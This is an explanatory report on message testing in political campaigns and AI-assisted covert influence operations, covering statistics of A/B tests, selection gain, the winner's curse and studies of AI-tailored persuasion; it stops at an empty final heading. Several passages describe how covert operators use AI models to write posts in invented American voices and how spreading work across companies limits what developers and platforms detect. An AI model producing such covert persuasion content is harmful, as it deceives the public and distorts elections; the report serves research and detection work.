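# Message testing in AI-assisted political persuasion and influence operations

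## What is a message test, and what does it measure?

In a message test, the tester shows two or more messages to different people and compares the results. Advertisers, charities and political campaigns all run such tests. Practitioners call each message a variant, and they call the test an A/B test when people are randomly assigned to variants. AI has made variants easier to write, both for campaigns that openly identify themselves and for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or public debate while hiding who is behind them. An operator (the person or organisation running either kind of effort) could in principle try out many messages when little is at stake, keep what works, and use it later when a vote is close. How well this works depends on what the test can measure, which is often less than the operator would like.

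### A test of two texts

Suppose a campaign wants voters to back a ballot measure that would raise the minimum wage, and it has two short texts. Text A is about fairness to workers. Text B is about the money that better-paid workers would spend in local shops. The campaign recruits 3,000 people and randomly assigns them to three groups of 1,000. One group reads A, one reads B, and the third, the control group, reads something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question about how they would vote. Support for the measure is 50% in the control group, 52% in the group that read A, and 55% in the group that read B.

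The persuasive effect of a message is the average change in attitude or vote choice that it causes, measured against a control group that did not see it. For example, a campaign might measure an effect of 2 points for message A and 5 points for message B. Without the control group, the campaign would know that B beat A by 3 points, but not whether B had won people over or A had put them off.

These numbers include some chance error. One group will usually happen to have a few more people who already liked the measure than another, and a different 3,000 people would have given slightly different results. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For the difference between two groups of n people each, where a share p would vote yes, it is roughly √(2p(1−p)/n), or 2.2 percentage points when p = 0.5 and n = 1,000.

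A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference only if it is at least about twice its standard error. B's 5-point effect meets that threshold, but A's 2-point effect and B's 3-point lead over A do not. Two equally good texts would show a gap of at least 3 points in nearly one test in five. With 4,000 people in each group, the standard error would halve to 1.1 points, and the same lead would be fairly convincing. Halving it again would take 16,000 people in each group, so detecting small differences between messages requires large samples.

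Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, ran a real test much like this one in June 2018. They paid 1,000 people a dollar each to judge ballot measures, using ten wordings of a minimum wage proposal and eight of a right-to-work law (a law against making union membership or dues a condition of employment). The minimum wage wordings produced no clear winner because nearly all were popular. One right-to-work wording, which opened with the protection of life, liberty and property, took an early lead, but the overall statistical test still could not rule out that the wording made no difference. The researchers had no control group because they wanted to find the most popular wording, not measure the effect of reading it.

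### Why chance has to decide who sees what

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody measured. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the message is the only remaining cause. If the campaign had instead sent text A to one town and text B to another, a 3-point gap might have come from differences between the towns.

An operator who compares likes on online posts has a worse version of this problem, because the platform chooses who sees each post, partly by who is likely to respond. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, had to guard against this even in the official A/B testing tool of Meta, Facebook's owner. The delivery algorithm can learn early which people respond to which ad and then show each ad to a different kind of person. To limit this, they used controls that someone comparing ordinary posts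 doesn't have. They split the budget evenly, launched every ad at the same moment, aimed for one showing per person, and set the system to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking engagement (clicks, likes, views, shares and replies).

People who respond to a post are also a poor sample of those who see it. Before their main experiment, Donati and Song advertised posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. In strongly Republican areas, 1.3% of the people reached left a comment, compared with 0.8% in strongly Democratic areas, and roughly three-quarters of the comments from the Republican areas leaned conservative. Judging the posts by their number of comments would therefore have made them look most effective where they were least liked. One-click reactions were more common in the Democratic areas, at about 10%, than in the Republican ones, at 7.5%.

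View counts are also noisy. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes AI-generated posts that received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The wording may explain some of that gap, but which account posted the text and who happened to share it probably explain more.

### Survey panels, live audiences and adaptive tests

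Campaigns mostly measure persuasion with paid survey panels. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that the testing company Swayable ran for 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign ad or, as a placebo, a public service announcement on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for the candidate or how favourably they felt.

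A typical ad had between about 350 and 720 viewers. On a yes-or-no question, 500 people per group would give a standard error of 3.2 points. Swayable's finer scale and background questions can reduce that error. But the average ad moved vote choice by only 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of race, so the result for any single ad is noisy. Hewitt and colleagues expect the effects to be much smaller outside the survey, where people aren't paid to watch.

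Message testing is a large improvement on the older method. According to Lempinen (2024), in *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising*, consultants used to show an ad to a focus group of 10 or 15 people and then follow their instincts, whereas testing companies now show ads to thousands of viewers and often have an answer within 24 hours. The method has spread quickly. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 US House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups in 2018, and in 20 of 36 in 2022.

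A live test uses the real audience, who do not know they are being tested. In their main experiment, Donati and Song showed a post for Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to about a million Facebook users in March and April 2025. Meta's tool randomly split the users into four groups, who saw the same post with no visible comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. The setting is natural and the sample is very large, but the advertiser gets only totals for each ad, broken down by day, gender and age group. It cannot follow a person from one click to the next or ask people what they think after seeing the post.

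An adaptive test can run in either place. It assigns more people to the better-performing variants as results come in, so fewer see the weak ones. Offer-Westort and colleagues ran their ballot-measure test this way. Most of their readers saw the leading right-to-work wording, so the test measured support for it more precisely than a fixed test, which would have given each wording about 125 readers. But a mediocre variant with a lucky start can draw people away from better ones, and adapting has no advantage when the variants are about equally good. A plain adaptive test may also assign too few people to the control group, so the operator finds a winner but can only roughly estimate its persuasive effect.

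### Engagement, attitudes and behaviour

Besides the setting, the operator has to choose which outcome to measure. The operator can count engagement, ask people about their attitudes, or record what they do, such as giving money or voting. The same variant can win on one of these measures and lose on another.

Donati and Song found a clear case of engagement and persuasion moving in opposite directions. Compared with no comments, opposing comments under an organisation's Facebook post raised clicks on the link by 15% and reactions, comments and shares by 43%, though the latter rise was only from about 20 people in every 100,000 to about 29. They then showed similar posts and comments to 3,868 people in a survey experiment with real donations. There the opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's message and cut donations to it by 7.2%. An advertiser looking only at its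 Facebook figures would have kept the version with opposing comments, despite the harm found in the survey. Reading the responses would not have helped much, since most of the extra interactions were supportive. The survey respondents were different people from the Facebook users.

Before the 2018 midterm elections, Nathaniel Lubin, who had run digital marketing for Barack Obama's campaign organisation, discussed tests of Facebook videos in an interview with Campaigns & Elections (*Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*). He said that engagement and persuasion were "uncorrelated" in these tests, and that the best videos overall were neither the most engaging nor the most persuasive.

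The choice of outcome matters outside elections too. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Stirring up negative emotion increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1%. Making climate change feel closer increased belief the most (2.3%), and writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most (2.6%). None of the 11 got people to do more of the one task that took real effort, which earned the planting of trees, and several got them to do less.

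Political campaigns care most about how people vote, but the secret ballot hides this. American public records show only whether a person voted. The smallest unit with a published result is the precinct, so a test on actual votes has to assign the message variants to whole places rather than individuals. In *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned 210 Florida ZIP codes to one of two Democratic ads about gun policy or to no ad before the 2018 midterms. They spent $60,000 on more than 1.1 million showings of at least three seconds.

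The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 points with a standard error of 0.85. That result is compatible with a gain or a loss of about a point and a half, a range that covers any effect a modest ad purchase is likely to have. Clicks did not show which ad worked better either. The ad with 24,832 clicks had a slightly lower estimated effect than the one with 17,185, though the difference was well within the noise. Nearly every campaign is therefore unable to rank several variants by the votes they win, and most settle for measuring what people say they will do.

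### Obama in 2012 and Trump in 2016

Donations are different because a campaign can count them to the dollar. Obama's 2012 re-election campaign built its email programme on this measure. For nearly every planned email, staff tested 12 to 18 variations on a share of subscribers, according to WFSU's *Bill Wants to Meet You* (2015). A case study by the trade publication MarketingSherpa (2013) describes how the team drew test groups at random from each segment of the list, found the best message, then tested three subject lines and sent the winning combination to the rest of the segment.

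The best-known of these emails was about the money that Obama's opponent, Mitt Romney, was raising. Leddy (2013), in *Crunching data in the campaign cave*, reports that the team tested a dozen subject lines. The test projected $2.5 million from "I will be outspent" and $545,000 from "Thankful every day". The campaign sent the first, which raised $2.6 million. (Smithsonian Magazine's *Uglier Campaign Fundraising Emails Make More Money* mentions 17 losing variants, perhaps because that figure counts combinations of text and subject line.) The forecast was close, but it was easier to get right because the test and the full mailing used the same list and the same outcome, a short time apart. The test measured which subject line got people who already supported Obama to give, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

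Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran variants in far greater numbers. The best count comes from an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg obtained, as reported in *Trump's campaign said it was better at Facebook. Facebook agrees* (The Star, 2018). Trump's campaign ran 5.9 million versions of its ads, and Hillary Clinton's ran 66,000. On the day of the final debate alone, it ran 175,000 variations, according to *Trump campaign's embrace of Facebook shows company's growing reach in elections* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). The campaign then spread the versions that got the most engagement. Between June and November, it spent 84% of its Facebook budget on ads asking people to do something, such as donate, compared with 56% for Clinton's campaign.

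The campaign's 5.9 million ad versions are evidence that it optimised heavily for engagement and donations, but not that it learned what changes votes. Benton Institute's *What Facebook Isn't Saying About Trump's and Clinton's Campaign Ads* puts the campaign's Facebook spending at roughly $70 million, or about $12 per version. At the roughly $9.60 per thousand showings that Donati and Song paid in 2025, $12 buys about 1,250 showings and perhaps half a dozen clicks. That may be enough to justify dropping an ad that everybody ignores, but it is far too little to measure persuasion.

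### What operators, AI developers and platforms can see

Both of these campaigns were open. Recipients knew who was asking for their money or their vote, though not what other people were being sent. When 190 people pooled their copies of one Obama appeal for ProPublica's *Reverse Engineering Obama’s Message Machine*, they found at least six versions. Influence operations differ from open campaigns in that they conceal more. OpenAI's definition, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), covers attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Either kind of operator may use AI or run a message test.

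The operator knows which variants it made and what it hoped to learn, and it gets back survey answers from a panel or counts from a platform, depending on the setting. An AI developer sees the work that goes through its model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for posts in English and Chinese in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, and used VPNs to hide their location. In a second case, described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the users also had the model edit their work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. The developer does not directly see how the public responded unless the operator feeds the figures back into the model or the developer's investigators find the posts.

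A platform, by contrast, knows which accounts posted, who saw each post and how they reacted, and for paid ads it can count the versions, as Facebook did in 2016. It cannot see the prompts or any survey the operator ran elsewhere. According to the summary of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. Recognising a message test requires both the variants and their results, and when a covert operation is spread over several companies, the operator may be the only one who has both.

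## How much does a campaign gain by testing its messages?

A message test is worth paying for only if some messages persuade more people than others and the campaign could not identify them without testing. Even then, a campaign that runs a small test will often choose the wrong message. Evidence from American elections suggests that testing five ads on 1,000 people each adds more than a percentage point of persuasive effect in some races and less than a tenth of a point in others. Those figures come from surveys taken right after people saw the ads, and the gain in votes is far smaller.

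### How much ads really differ

The best evidence is an archive of 146 Swayable experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. It included every test of a candidate ad that met their criteria, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

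The value of testing depends on how much individual ads differ from that average. Their measured effects exaggerate the differences because each includes some chance error. Hewitt and colleagues separated the true differences from this error with a random-effects meta-analysis. The method uses the fact that when sources of variation are independent, the squares of their standard deviations (roughly, the typical distances from the average) add up. For example, if the measured effects had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the standard error was 2 points, the true effects would have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2²) = 1.5 points.

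The estimates of this true spread were 1.5 points in 2018, 0.5 in the 2020 downballot races and 0.3 in the presidential race. The average effects were also small, and the spread was about half the average across the three sets of elections. If true effects follow a normal curve, about one ad in six is at least 50% more persuasive than the average ad.

The estimates are fairly uncertain even with this much data. For the 2020 downballot races, the 95% interval for the spread in ads' persuasiveness runs from 0 to 0.85 points, so those ads may all have been about equally persuasive. In a simulation in the paper's *Online Appendix* (2024), analysts see only a handful of ads, and their estimates of the spread vary wildly. A single campaign therefore can't work out from its own few tests how much testing is worth.

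The archive also covers only one company's left-leaning clients. Four of the paper's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable. The other four did the analysis, although one of these, Luke Hewitt, worked for the company in 2020. For most surveys, Swayable kept no record of who dropped out. It could reconstruct dropout for 22 of the 2020 experiments. About 4% of people in those experiments left after seeing a video, and dropout clearly depended on which video they saw in only one of the 22. In 2018, people who saw the placebo skipped more questions than those who saw an ad. This could bias the average effect for 2018 but should matter less for differences between ads.

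An earlier paper appears to reach the opposite conclusion about how much ads vary. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) found that effectiveness does not vary greatly between ads. It tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In most weeks between March and election day, 1,000 recruits watched one of two new campaign ads, both, or a car insurance ad. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study also could not rule out that every ad worked equally well (p = 0.07). Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups did about as well as the candidates' own.

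But Coppock and colleagues put the true spread in vote choice at about 2 points, larger than any later estimate. The two papers differ mainly over what to compare the data with. A spread of a point or two is small compared with either party's starting support, but large compared with an average effect of 0.7 points. For presidential ads, the later estimate of 0.3 points is probably the better guide, because it is based on about 300,000 respondents instead of 34,000. The ads and the election were different, though, so the spread may have been wider in 2016.

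### Can experts pick the winner without a test?

If consultants could spot the best ad by watching it, a campaign would have little reason to test. Hewitt and colleagues looked for rules an expert might use to do this. They had research assistants rate each ad on features that academics and campaign staff consider important, including its tone, messenger, intended emotions and use of facts. They then checked which features went with larger effects.

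Hardly any features of ads made them consistently more persuasive. In 2018, ads that focused mainly on policy issues moved vote choice by 2.2 points more than other ads, but in 2020 they did slightly worse than the rest. Ads that aimed to provoke anger had an advantage of 3 points in 2018 and 0.4 points or less in 2020. Out of 39 comparisons, only one gave a statistically significant result in the same direction in every set of elections where the researchers checked it. Pushier ads improved viewers' opinion of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably change vote choice. Even that finding is uncertain, because the raters often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

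The ads' main features together explained between none and about a third of the variation in their effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Explaining a third would be useful to a campaign that knew beforehand which features would matter that year. A feature that nobody rated might predict the effects better, and the researchers could study only ads that campaigns had thought worth producing.

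Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected effects to be much larger than they were, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better than the others.

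Chance error in the measured effects may explain some of this failure. The experiment had about 390 responses per message, so even a perfect forecaster could not have matched the results exactly. But that would not explain why experience made no difference. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reports that Broockman has also said the experts did not agree with one another. If they had shared real knowledge that the experiment was too noisy to confirm, their predictions should at least have resembled each other.

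The same pattern appears outside politics. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied forecasts of the results of 100 research projects and found that expertise in a field did not make people more accurate. More confident forecasters were less accurate on average. A small group of forecasters was unusually good across many studies, so a campaign might do somewhat better by recording how accurate its staff's predictions are. Without such a record, it has little reason to expect its favourite ad to do better than the others on the shortlist.

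### Calculating the selection gain

The natural measure of what a test adds is the selection gain, the extra persuasive effect a campaign gets from using the test's winner instead of picking one of the tested ads at random. It depends on the spread of the ads' true effects (s), the standard error of each ad's result (e) and the number of ads (k). The calculation assumes that both the true effects and the chance errors are normally distributed.

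1. The measured results vary because the ads differ and because of chance. Their standard deviation is √(s² + e²).
2. The best of k results will on average be m of these standard deviations above the mean. Here m is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.564 for two ads, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten.
3. Only part of that lead is real. On average, the real share is s²/(s² + e²), the fraction of the variation that comes from true differences.

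Multiplying the lead by its real share gives:

**selection gain = s × s/√(s² + e²) × m**

Suppose a campaign tests five ads on 1,000 people each with a yes-or-no question, and about half of each group says yes. The standard error of each group's result is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. This is lower than the 2.2 points for a difference between two groups because it excludes the control group's sampling error. That error doesn't affect how the ads rank, since it raises or lowers every ad's score by the same amount.

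The table shows, in percentage points, how much the campaign gains in each of the three sets of elections and how much it would gain from a much larger test or a perfect one.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects (s) | Gain with 1,000 people per ad | Gain with 10,000 people per ad | Gain from a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
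| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Testing each ad on 1,000 people would have let the 2018 campaigns improve on a random choice by about half the average ad's effect. In the 2020 presidential race, the improvement would have been about 8% of the average effect. The spread of true effects was five times smaller in that race, but the absolute gain from testing was about 18 times smaller. The gain fell more than the spread because when ads are more alike, choosing the best one matters less and the same test is less likely to identify it.

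These figures are rough, and the errors could go either way. A campaign chooses among its own ads, so the spread within each experiment is arguably the right one to use. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that spread at 1.26, 0.37 and 0.33 points, which gives gains of 0.91, 0.10 and 0.08. But the spreads in the table come from answers on a scale of 0 to 10, while the standard error is for a yes-or-no question. When the researchers recoded the answers as support or opposition, the spreads rose to 1.67, 0.66 and 0.50, which gives gains of 1.41, 0.30 and 0.18. If background questions halved the standard error, the gains in the table would be 1.54, 0.31 and 0.12. With any of these adjustments, testing was still valuable in 2018 and much less so in 2020.

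### More variants or more respondents?

A campaign can also try to gain more by testing more variants, since m grows with their number. But m grows slowly, and if the total number of respondents stays the same, fewer of them see each variant.

With the 2020 downballot spread of 0.5 points and a total of 5,000 respondents, a campaign gains 0.18 points by testing five variants, 0.17 with ten, 0.15 with twenty and only 0.09 with a hundred. Testing a hundred variants leaves just 50 respondents for each, so which one wins is mostly chance. With 100,000 respondents, the best number of variants rises to between ten and twenty, and the gain rises to about 0.55 points.

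For video ads, production is a larger expense than testing. Based on conversations with practitioners, Hewitt and colleagues assumed that another ad costs $15,000 to make and each respondent costs $2.50, so one extra ad costs as much as 6,000 respondents. AI can produce many variants of a written message for almost nothing, but an operator still has to pay for respondents to test them.

These figures assume that message effects follow a normal curve. If a few messages were far more persuasive than the rest, testing many messages on small groups would work better than the figures suggest, because even a noisy test would detect a very large effect. The ads in the archive show little sign of such outliers, but professionals made them for similar purposes, and a more varied set of messages might include some.

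### Choosing a winner takes less evidence than proving one

The gains above come from using whichever ad scored highest, even if its lead over the others isn't statistically significant. Proving that one ad beats another takes much more data.

Suppose the true effects of two ads differ by 0.5 points, which is about the typical gap between two randomly chosen ads in the 2020 downballot races. Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (called 80% power) with a significance threshold of 5%. For a yes-or-no question where about half say yes, the number of people needed per ad is:

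**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000**

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the required power. The test would need 314,000 people in total, which would cost about $785,000 at $2.50 per person. Detecting a 3-point difference would take only about 4,400 people per ad, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

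With 1,000 people per ad, the better of these two ads would come out ahead about 59% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence but still a better guide than choosing at random. With 10,000 people per ad, the better one would come out ahead 76% of the time.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) criticises technology companies for using significance tests to make this kind of choice, because the tests ignore the size of the possible gains and other uses of the company's resources. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* instead values an experiment by the expected effect of whatever the firm implements, minus a fixed cost for each person tested. By this measure, a campaign should add respondents only while the expected improvement in its choice of message is worth more than they cost.

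This approach suits political ads better than most website changes. The changes that companies such as Netflix test tend to have effects centred near zero, so launching an unproven one can easily do harm. The average political ad helps a little, so a campaign that picks the wrong one from a decent set will usually still benefit, but by less. An operator who wants to learn a general lesson for later use, such as whether one kind of appeal works better than another, needs a sample closer to the 157,000 people than the 1,000.

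### Why the winner's score is too high

The ad that scores highest in a test is usually better than average, but luck has usually raised its score too. With a new audience, it still tends to beat the average ad, but by less than it did in the test. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The selection-gain calculation shows how much a test can overstate the winning ad's effect. With five ads, 1,000 people per ad and the 2020 downballot spread, the winner's score will on average be 1.93 points above the mean, but its true effect will be only 0.18 points above. The campaign would typically measure an effect of about 3.1 points for an ad whose true effect is about 1.4. In the 2018 races, where ads differed more, the winner would score about 4.8 points and have a true effect of about 3.5.

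Inflated scores also appear in the industry's material. Swayable's *What Persuades Voters?*, a slide deck about its 2020 tests, puts the average effect of 1,146 ads and other videos at about 1 point, "with the best ones getting above 5 points", and uses this range to argue for testing. If every video had a true effect of exactly 1 point, chance alone would be expected to push the highest result above 5 points if the standard error were about 1.2 points or more. A yes-or-no question with 1,000 people in each group has a standard error of 2.2 points. Hewitt and colleagues' estimates, which remove this noise, make a true effect of 5 points very unlikely for the candidate ads of 2020.

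Looking only at statistically significant results makes the distortion worse. Coppock and colleagues point out that if they had published only their four most striking results on candidate favourability, readers would have seen one large success and three failures, and might have built theories about what made those ads, dates or audiences special. The full set of results gave no strong evidence that they were special.

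A campaign can correct for the winner's curse by shrinking each score towards the average. According to *Overcoming the winner's curse*, when true effects in A/B tests follow a normal curve, the campaign should keep a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the ad's lead over the average. That fraction is 9% in the downballot example and 47% in the 2018 example. Calculating it requires a good estimate of s, which most campaigns don't have. A campaign can instead test the winner again on new people and use only the second result.

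The winner's curse is mild when the real differences between variants are large compared with the chance error. That probably helps explain why the Obama campaign's forecast for its best-known email was so accurate. Differences that large are rare in persuasion tests, so an operator who runs many tests and takes each winning score at face value will greatly overestimate how much it has learned.

### From survey points to votes

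Gains are much smaller in a real election than in a survey. The *Online Appendix* compares Swayable's results with two studies of television advertising and estimates that seeing an ad once in a survey has very roughly 100 times the effect of seeing it once on television. Individual estimates range from about 60 to 130. At a ratio of 100, the average 2020 downballot ad would win about 12 votes for every 100,000 viewings, and choosing the winner of the five-ad test would add about two more.

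But campaigns buy many showings. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that wins one net vote for every $200 it spends on television, a figure from earlier research. For each budget, they tried different numbers of ads and respondents, simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination, and had the campaign air whichever ad scored highest. They then counted the votes the campaign won with the money left after testing.

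The best strategy was spending about 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 without testing and 15,197 more with it. The richer campaign has five times the money but gains nearly ten times as many votes from testing, because it can afford a better test and then show the winning message to more people. In a race with 5 million voters, those gains equal about 0.03% and 0.3% of the vote, so they would matter only in a close contest.

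In a smaller example, making six ads and testing them on 20,000 people costs $125,000 more than making one ad. The researchers estimate that each extra vote would cost about $83, less than half the cost of winning it by buying more airtime.

These results probably overstate the gain from testing in a race like the 2020 presidential one. The simulations use an average of all three sets of elections, and the large differences between ads in 2018 raise the spread. By the selection-gain formula with a yes-or-no question, the six-ad test would raise the average effect by a little over 40% using the pooled figures, but by only about 16% using the 2020 presidential figures. If the ads hardly differed, a campaign would do best to spend nothing on testing.

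The simulations also assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey, so the ad that does best in the survey also does best on television. As far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly, since it would require measuring the effects of many ads on real votes. They cite encouraging but indirect evidence from research on other kinds of messages, where the versions that did better on measures of attitudes mostly also did better on measures of behaviour.

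Timing is a particular worry because Swayable measured effects within minutes, while Coppock, Green and Porter cite field experiments in which the effects of political ads faded quickly. If all ads fade at the same rate, their ranking stays the same and the campaign can run the winner close to election day. But if some last longer, the ad that wins in the survey may gain fewer votes than a lower-scoring ad with a more lasting effect.

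## Do different audiences need different messages?

The calculations so far assume that a campaign shows everyone the same message. Many campaigns instead use microtargeting, giving each group or person the message predicted to work best on them. One view of persuasion is that people with different values and interests respond to different arguments, so the persuader should fit the message to the listener. The other view is that a message that works well on one group usually works well on the rest.

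The answer also affects how much an operator can learn from testing. If different groups rank messages in the same order, the operator can use results from one group to learn about the others. If they don't, the operator has to test each group separately, with fewer people in each test.

### A different ranking, not just a different effect

Suppose a campaign has two ads and two audiences, younger and older voters. Ad A moves younger voters by 4 points and older voters by 2. Ad B moves younger voters by 2 points and older voters by 1. Younger voters respond twice as strongly to both ads, but Ad A works better with both groups, so the campaign gains nothing by showing them different ads.

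Now suppose A moves younger voters by 4 points and older voters by 1, while B moves them by 2 and 3. Either ad on its own would average 2.5 points. Showing A to younger voters and B to older ones would average 3.5 points. In general:

**gain from targeting = average across groups of the best ad's effect in each group − average effect of the best single ad**

This gain is zero whenever the same ad is best in every group. It can't be negative if the campaign knows the true effects, but a campaign relying on noisy test results may choose the wrong ad for some groups and do worse than with a single ad. To justify tailoring, a campaign therefore needs evidence that the best ad differs between groups. An ad can work better on Democrats than on Republicans and still be the best ad for both.

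The order of messages from most to least persuasive seems rarely to change much between audiences. The 59 experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran in 2016 found that ads' effects differed little by viewers' party or by whether they lived in a battleground state, according to a summary by Climate Advocacy Lab. This suggests that targeting would add little, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers could barely distinguish the ads' effects in the whole sample, so a change in the ads' order between Democrats and Republicans would have been even harder to detect.

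### Choosing among existing ads

The best evidence for targeting comes from experiments that Ben Tappin and colleagues ran in 2022, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either watched one video ad about a policy or, as a control, read basic information about it. The policy was either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) or a universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on which people.

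In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to a control group or to see a randomly chosen ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model picked for them. Comparing the last two groups isolates what targeting adds to an ordinary message test.

Targeting ads by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best ad. Combining several characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, added no further benefit. The benefit of targeting varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

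A 70% improvement could be small in absolute terms, such as from 1 point to 1.7, or large, such as from 5 to 8.5. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) summarises the results by issue. Both random and optimised messages moved opinion on basic income, but only microtargeting clearly shifted opinion on immigration. One plausible reason is that immigration divides the parties more sharply, so an argument that appeals to one side does little for the other, though this is a guess based on only two issues.

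A well-funded campaign could afford a test like this. Surveying 23,000 people would cost about $57,500 at the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assumed.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a similar two-stage design with five ads against Joe Biden in 2020. Targeting had a small effect overall and a larger one among voters who supported neither party and hadn't yet voted. But the study compared targeted ads with randomly assigned ones, so some of the gain may have come from showing the weaker ads less often, which doesn't require targeting.

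### Having AI write for each reader

A language model can write a new message for every reader at almost no cost, while Tappin and colleagues could only choose among existing ads. But their targeting relied on measured effects, and a language model given a reader's age and party usually has no data on which argument will work.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an early test of this with 8,587 people and GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Some participants read a message GPT-4 had tailored to up to nine of their own characteristics. Others read one tailored to the wrong characteristics, or one written to be as persuasive as possible without personal data.

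Across four issues, untargeted messages moved opinion by an average of 6.2 points, correctly targeted ones by 4.8 and wrongly targeted ones by 3.1. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, correct targeting did significantly worse than no targeting. Each extra characteristic added an average of 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

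Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive case for a policy may depend little on who reads it, or that GPT-4 may have portrayed each group's beliefs inaccurately or stereotypically. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with Teeny and Matz that the result doesn't rule out AI improving personalised persuasion. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

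*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored messages with conversations. One experiment was on immigration, with 1,862 people, and the other was on how schools handle controversial topics, with 1,819. About a third of each sample were controls, who read or chatted about board games. GPT-4 tried to move everyone else away from their existing views. One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to details such as their age, religion, income and party. The other two groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued directly with one group and asked the other questions that might lead them to change their own minds.

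Most of these treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message, and the question-based conversation was often the weakest. The pattern was similar among people who started with liberal, conservative or neutral views, but those subgroups had only 49 to 166 readers for each type of written message.

The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more. Tailoring could therefore have made the messages a quarter more persuasive without the researchers noticing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an average benefit from personalisation of 0.43 points, well below what these experiments could reliably detect.

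Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument of each text. The generic and tailored messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. Their result is therefore good evidence that presenting an argument differently to each reader adds little, but weaker evidence about whether different groups need different arguments.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of attitudes. Each participant read six social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three posts and people wrote the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone quite different.

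In the first experiment, with 658 people, the tailored posts did not raise significantly more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, the tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for the generic posts. Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, so the difference in results is a reason for caution. The posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so some of a tailored post's gain may have come from the others. A charity that sends people one appeal might see a smaller benefit.

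### Why the studies disagree

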